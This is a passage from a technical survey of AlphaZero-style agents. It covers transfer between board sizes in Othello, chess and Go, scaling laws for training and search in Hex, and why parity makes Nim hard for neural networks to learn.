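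The networks lost less strength when they moved from large boards to small ones than the other way around. In Othello, the network trained on 6×6 was 535 points below the network trained on 8×8 when both played on 8×8, while the network trained on 8×8 was only 144 points behind on 6×6. Soemers and colleagues usually found that transfer worked better from small boards to large ones. Fujita trained for the same number of rounds on every board instead of the same number of hours, and the different result supports the suspicion that which direction worked better in the earlier experiments depended heavily on how well the opponents had trained.

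### A better start for further training

A network that plays badly on a larger board may still be a good starting point for training there, as the chess network AlphaGateau shows. In *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, Rigaux and Kashima (2024) represent each square as a node and each possible move as an edge. Their graph neural network scores every edge, of which there are 455 on a 5×5 board and 1,858 on the standard 8×8 board.

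After 100 rounds of training on 5×5 chess, AlphaGateau had a rating of 807 on the standard board. Its rating rose to 1,181 after a couple of rounds of further training on 8×8 chess and to 1,876 after 100. By the Elo formula, the network trained only on 5×5 chess would score about 0.2% of the points in games against the final network. These ratings are relative to the other networks in the experiment, so they don't correspond to human chess ratings.

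The 807 still shows some transfer, because a scaled-down AlphaZero reached only 667 after 500 rounds on the standard board, although Rigaux and Kashima had put little effort into tuning it. The rules for moving a knight transferred, but they point out a move in one 8×8 game where the 5×5 network seems to undervalue its knight, probably because knights have less room on a 5×5 board and are worth less there.

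It is less clear how much the small board helped the final network. A GNN with half as many layers, trained from scratch on the standard board, reached a similar rating in roughly as many rounds and with about as much computing time. Rigaux and Kashima did not train the larger network from scratch on the standard board, and they trained each network only once.

Fujita compared transformers that started with weights trained on small boards to transformers that started with random weights. Those with small-board weights improved faster in Gomoku and Othello, and in Gomoku they stayed ahead throughout training. Starting with small-board weights had little or no benefit in Connect 4.

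The advantage can also disappear with longer training. For the master's thesis *Curriculum Learning in the game of Go*, Oppenhuis (2025) moved networks trained on 5×5 and 7×7 boards to larger ones. In a tournament of versions trained for one or three hours on 9×9, the three-hour transferred networks won 81–88% of their games, while the three-hour network trained from scratch won 16%. In a tournament of 12-hour and 24-hour versions, the 24-hour transferred networks won 67–77%, and the 24-hour network trained from scratch won 69%.

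On 7×7, the network trained from scratch had overtaken the others by 24 hours, with 83% compared with 54–68%. Oppenhuis suggests that the transferred networks may have got stuck in strategies suited to the small board. This is plausible in Go, because Black can capture the entire 5×5 board with perfect play, which makes 5×5 games a poor model of larger ones. However, each network had only one training run, so the final differences may be due to chance.

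### Predicting performance instead of transferring weights

Small boards can be useful even if no network moves from one size to another. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 separate AlphaZero agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks of different sizes and training runs of different lengths. The ratings put perfect play at zero. Between the level of random play and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training is roughly

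510·log₁₀(C) − 430·n − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the width of the board. Setting the rating to zero gives about 3 × 10^14 operations for perfect play on 7×7 and 1.6 × 10^16 on 9×9. Each extra row and column multiplies the requirement by about seven.

The same formula fits every board size, so Jones could fit it to small boards and predict the results on larger ones. The prediction error shrank exponentially as the fit included more board sizes. But Jones trained each agent on the board size it played on, so the formula predicts how much training a new agent would need on a larger board, not whether an agent trained on a smaller board could play well there. If the pattern continued to 19×19, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much training as on 9×9. Jones tested no board larger than 9×9, the largest size for which a perfect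 player was available for comparison.

Playing strength also scales regularly with training in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found nearly identical scaling exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, although Pentago games are shorter and have many more legal moves per position.

Jones also measured how far search can replace training. On 9×9, an agent trained ten times as much could keep the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search (for example, 20 nodes per move instead of 300). More search generally improved play until the gains levelled off, with no sign of lookahead pathology.

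These two results give a rough idea of how much more training or search a larger board requires. If one extra row and column requires seven times as much training, and search can substitute for training at the same rate on every board size, then an agent with no extra training would need about ten times as much search to keep its rating. This estimate assumes that the agent trained on the larger board. A network trained only on a smaller board would probably need more search, and if it misjudges a pattern that never occurred in training, extra search may not correct the error.

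### Carrying over solutions

Another approach is to reuse the solution to a smaller problem. In *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search*, Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues (2023) looked for graphs with as many edges as possible but no cycles of three or four nodes. They treated this as a one-player game in which each move adds or removes an edge.

A single AlphaZero network was trained jointly on graphs of different sizes, such as 80 to 100 nodes, with smaller graphs padded to a common size. Joint training lets the network use what it learns on one size for the others, but it doesn't test transfer to sizes the network hasn't seen.

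When each attempt started from a graph without edges, AlphaZero did well up to about 30 nodes but fell behind on larger graphs, where attempts took up to 434 moves. It did much better when it started from a good graph with one to four fewer nodes, and 30 moves were then enough. For many graph sizes, AlphaZero used this method to find graphs with more edges than any previously known.

The improvement came from the starting graphs, not from learned guidance. Tabu search is a local search that uses no network and avoids undoing its recent moves. With the same kind of starting graphs, it tied the learned method at 41 sizes between 54 and 100 nodes and was one edge ahead at the other six.

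## Nim: a game in which part of the board says nothing about the whole

A network trained on small Othello or Gomoku boards can misjudge some patterns on a large board and still be useful, because the rest of the board usually indicates the right move. Such errors do much more harm in Nim. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

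### The winning rule

To find out who is winning, write each heap's size in binary and look at the columns. A column counts as 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and as 0 otherwise. The resulting binary number is the nim-sum. If it is zero, the player to move loses against correct play. If it is anything else, that player can win. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 have a nim-sum of zero:

| Heap | Twos | Ones |
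|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 |

With heaps of 1, 2 and 3 counters, the player to move loses. If the third heap had 2 counters, the nim-sum would be 1, and the player to move would win by taking the heap of one. That leaves two equal heaps, and the winner can then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other heap.

The rule works because every move changes one heap, and so at least one column. A move from a nim-sum of zero must then leave a nonzero one. From a nonzero nim-sum, a player can always return to zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digit in every odd column, which makes the heap smaller. A player who keeps doing this eventually leaves an empty board. The rule is short and holds at any size, like the formula for clearing a block in Blocksworld.

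Whether a Nim position is lost depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, and parity depends on every item in the count. Suppose there are 20 heaps, all sizes from 0 to 15 are equally likely, and a cloth covers one heap. Whatever the other 19 heaps contain, exactly one of the 16 possible sizes for the covered heap makes the nim-sum zero. The chance that the position is lost is therefore 1 in 16 both before and after looking at the other 19 heaps. In Go or chess, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead.

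This also makes the rule hard to learn. Training improves a network in small steps, by strengthening features that weakly predict the answer. In the 20-heap example, a feature that leaves out even one heap doesn't predict the outcome at all.

### Five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a separate AlphaZero-style agent for each of three starting boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the second added a heap of 11, and the third added heaps of 11 and 13. A recurrent network, which reads the board one counter at a time, supplied the policy and value for MCTS. The results below come from the paper's January 2026 revision.

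They propose two standards of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, while an expert finds the best move in every legal position. These standards can differ greatly. If the game starts with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1, the only winning first move is to take the whole heap of 2. Every move after that takes a single counter, so an agent can become a champion by memorising the first move. To be an expert, it also has to know the best move when the heap of 2 remains but some of the single counters are gone, which depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

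Zhou and Riis measured champion-level play by rating each agent against its own earlier versions. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. This measure is weaker than their definition of a champion, because an agent can beat its earlier versions and still lose to a perfect player.

The expert measure was how often the network was right about individual positions. The policy was right if its top-ranked move was a winning one. With five heaps it was right much more often than random moves were, but with seven it was right almost equally often. The table shows how often the value network correctly classified positions as won or lost. The last column, calculated from the nim-sum, shows the accuracy of answering "won" every time.

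| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network | Always answering "won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50% accuracy as guessing, but most Nim positions are won for the player to move. The 90% accuracy with five heaps is therefore no evidence that the network had learned to tell won positions from lost ones. The tests with six and seven heaps used 10,000 random positions, and unless unusually many of these were lost, the network did much worse than it would have by always answering "won". One likely reason is that the players in a training game take turns and one of them loses, so about half the positions are labelled "lost". A network that had learned only this proportion would give values near zero, with the sign mostly down to chance. The policy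 results are better evidence that the network's guidance weakened as the board grew.

The five-heap agent may have done better than the seven-heap agent because it could memorise positions. If each of the 500 rounds used 100 games, and these were about as long as random games, the five-heap agent saw each possible position about 130 times on average, and the seven-heap agent just over once. With seven heaps, the network therefore had to generalise to positions it had rarely or never seen.

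Zhou and Riis did not test transfer between board sizes. Each agent trained on the board it played on, and its policy network worked only at that size. Their results show that learned guidance can disappear as a problem grows, even when the agent trains at the larger size. A network that cannot evaluate unfamiliar positions with seven heaps would presumably do no better with eight.

### What search could repair

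In one position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move was to take 7 counters from the last heap. The policy gave 97.4% of its probability to taking 8. In more than 4 million simulations, the search tried the winning move only about nine times.

In a six-heap position, the policy also preferred a losing move, but gave it a probability of only 47.4%. The search gave the winning move 0.3% of its first 1,024 simulations, 54% of 65,536 and 99% of 4 million. Search could correct this weak preference, but it needed far more simulations than the 60 per move that the agent used in play.

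On the seven-heap starting board, the policy gave all the moves similar probabilities, and the value network rated the resulting positions close to zero. Three of the 49 moves win. After 4 million simulations, two of them had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the search, less than the 2% that each move would get in an equal split. (Zhou and Riis misidentify the third.)

### The network or the training loop?

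AlphaZero trains its network on games that the same network guides. When that guidance is poor, the outcome of a game is weak evidence of whether a position in it was winning with perfect play, so the training labels are often wrong. The failure could come from this loop or from the network's difficulty with parity.

Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a policy and a value for every position, and kept the rest of the five-heap training unchanged. The table chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. So the loop could produce good training targets on this small board, but the network learned poorly from them. A table cannot generalise, though, and this one worked because training revisited the same few thousand positions. They did not try it with seven heaps, where it might well have failed too, so this experiment doesn't explain the collapse there.

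They also changed the rules so that one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time and save the rest for later turns, and the agent learned this within ten rounds. This result makes a fault in the program or its representation of the board less likely, but it is weak evidence about parity in particular, because this version of the game is easier in every way.

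Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, replaced self-play with supervised learning on a million positions of 20 heaps with up to 15 counters each. Every position was labelled with all its winning moves. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 80% of the positions, chose a winning move in only about 8% of the test positions, close to the rate for random moves. Since the network failed even with perfect labels, the errors that self-play introduces cannot be the only problem.

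Riis also proves that a network of reasonable size cannot play Nim perfectly once there are enough heaps, if the number of layers is fixed and the weights and thresholds stay within a fixed range. This result does not explain why the networks in the earlier Nim experiments failed, although the paper's first version, from November 2024, presents its theory as resolving a controversy over those experiments. A network whose thresholds can grow with the input can compute parity by counting the 1s in a column, with one unit for each possible total. For 20 heaps and four columns, that takes about 80 units. Riis's network had 256 in each hidden layer, so probably it was large enough to compute the nim-sum and training failed to find a way to do it. Zhou and Riis's recurrent network could in principle have kept a running nim-sum as it read the board.

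Other designs might do better. Zhou and Riis note that their network is sensitive to the order of the heaps, which makes no difference in Nim. They left networks that are not sensitive to order, and newer versions of AlphaZero, for later work.

### Making parity easier

Riis's network did learn the task when it also received the position before the opponent's last move. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent takes one counter from the 5. Only that heap has changed, from 101 to 100 in binary, so the nim-sum is now 1. Taking one counter from the 3 brings the nim-sum back to zero. The network has to compare two versions of one heap instead of combining all 20. It chose a winning move in 21% of test positions after one pass through the data, 54% after 23 passes and more than 99.9% after 178.

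This method works only if the earlier position had a nim-sum of zero, as it did in every training and test example. On the first move of a game, or after a mistake, the comparison gives only the change in the nim-sum, not its value. The network can therefore keep a winning position without being an expert at Nim in general.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use intermediate steps. If both players always take a single counter, the number of moves equals the number of counters, so the first player wins exactly when that number is odd. This gives the last digit of the nim-sum, even though each move is trivial. Riis designed a similar fixed way of playing for each of the other digits and trained a network to imitate all four. By playing each position out in these ways, the program correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost. With only the first way of playing, it got 76.8%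 right.

The steps have to be almost perfect. If 1% of moves are wrong and each mistake reverses the winner, the result is right 68% of the time after 50 moves and 51% after 200. Riis also derived the four ways of playing from the known solution and left open whether self-play could discover them.

### Parity outside Nim

Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players always have the same moves available. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size. If a position splits into independent parts, the nim-sum of their equivalent heap sizes determines who wins. A network could evaluate every part correctly and still be unable to combine those evaluations to find the winner.

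Chess is not an impartial game, but Zhou and Riis show a chess position in which groups of pawns imitate a small Nim game. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, initially gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. Its value network evaluated both moves correctly, and with so few pawns involved, the search preferred the winning move after only three nodes.

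Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found that AlphaZero played two other games well but not perfectly. These were Connect Four, which is not impartial, and Chomp, an impartial game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular bar and try to avoid the poisoned corner. Parity of the kind found in Nim is therefore not the only thing that can keep a strong player from playing perfectly. Showing the network earlier positions did not close the gap between strong and perfect play on rectangular Chomp boards, perhaps because a bite can affect many rows at once, while a move in Nim changes one independent heap.

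Training on the moves of a perfect player helped more. With this addition, the agent made no mistakes in full test games of Chomp on a 10×11 board and few on a 9×10 board. In Connect Four, it still made mistakes, but the first came later in the game. Like an optimal planner, a perfect player can supply training data only for problems small enough to solve.

Overlooking part of the state matters less in most of the planning problems researchers have used to test transfer than it does in Nim. In Blocksworld, overlooking one block usually changes the estimated distance to the goal by only a few steps. Ciphers are closer to Nim, because their designers try to ensure that a nearly correct key looks no better than any other wrong key. Yet Tönshoff and Grohe's network shortened the search on their hardest unsatisfiable cipher formulas, perhaps because a good branching order helps even when no partial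 solution looks more promising than another.
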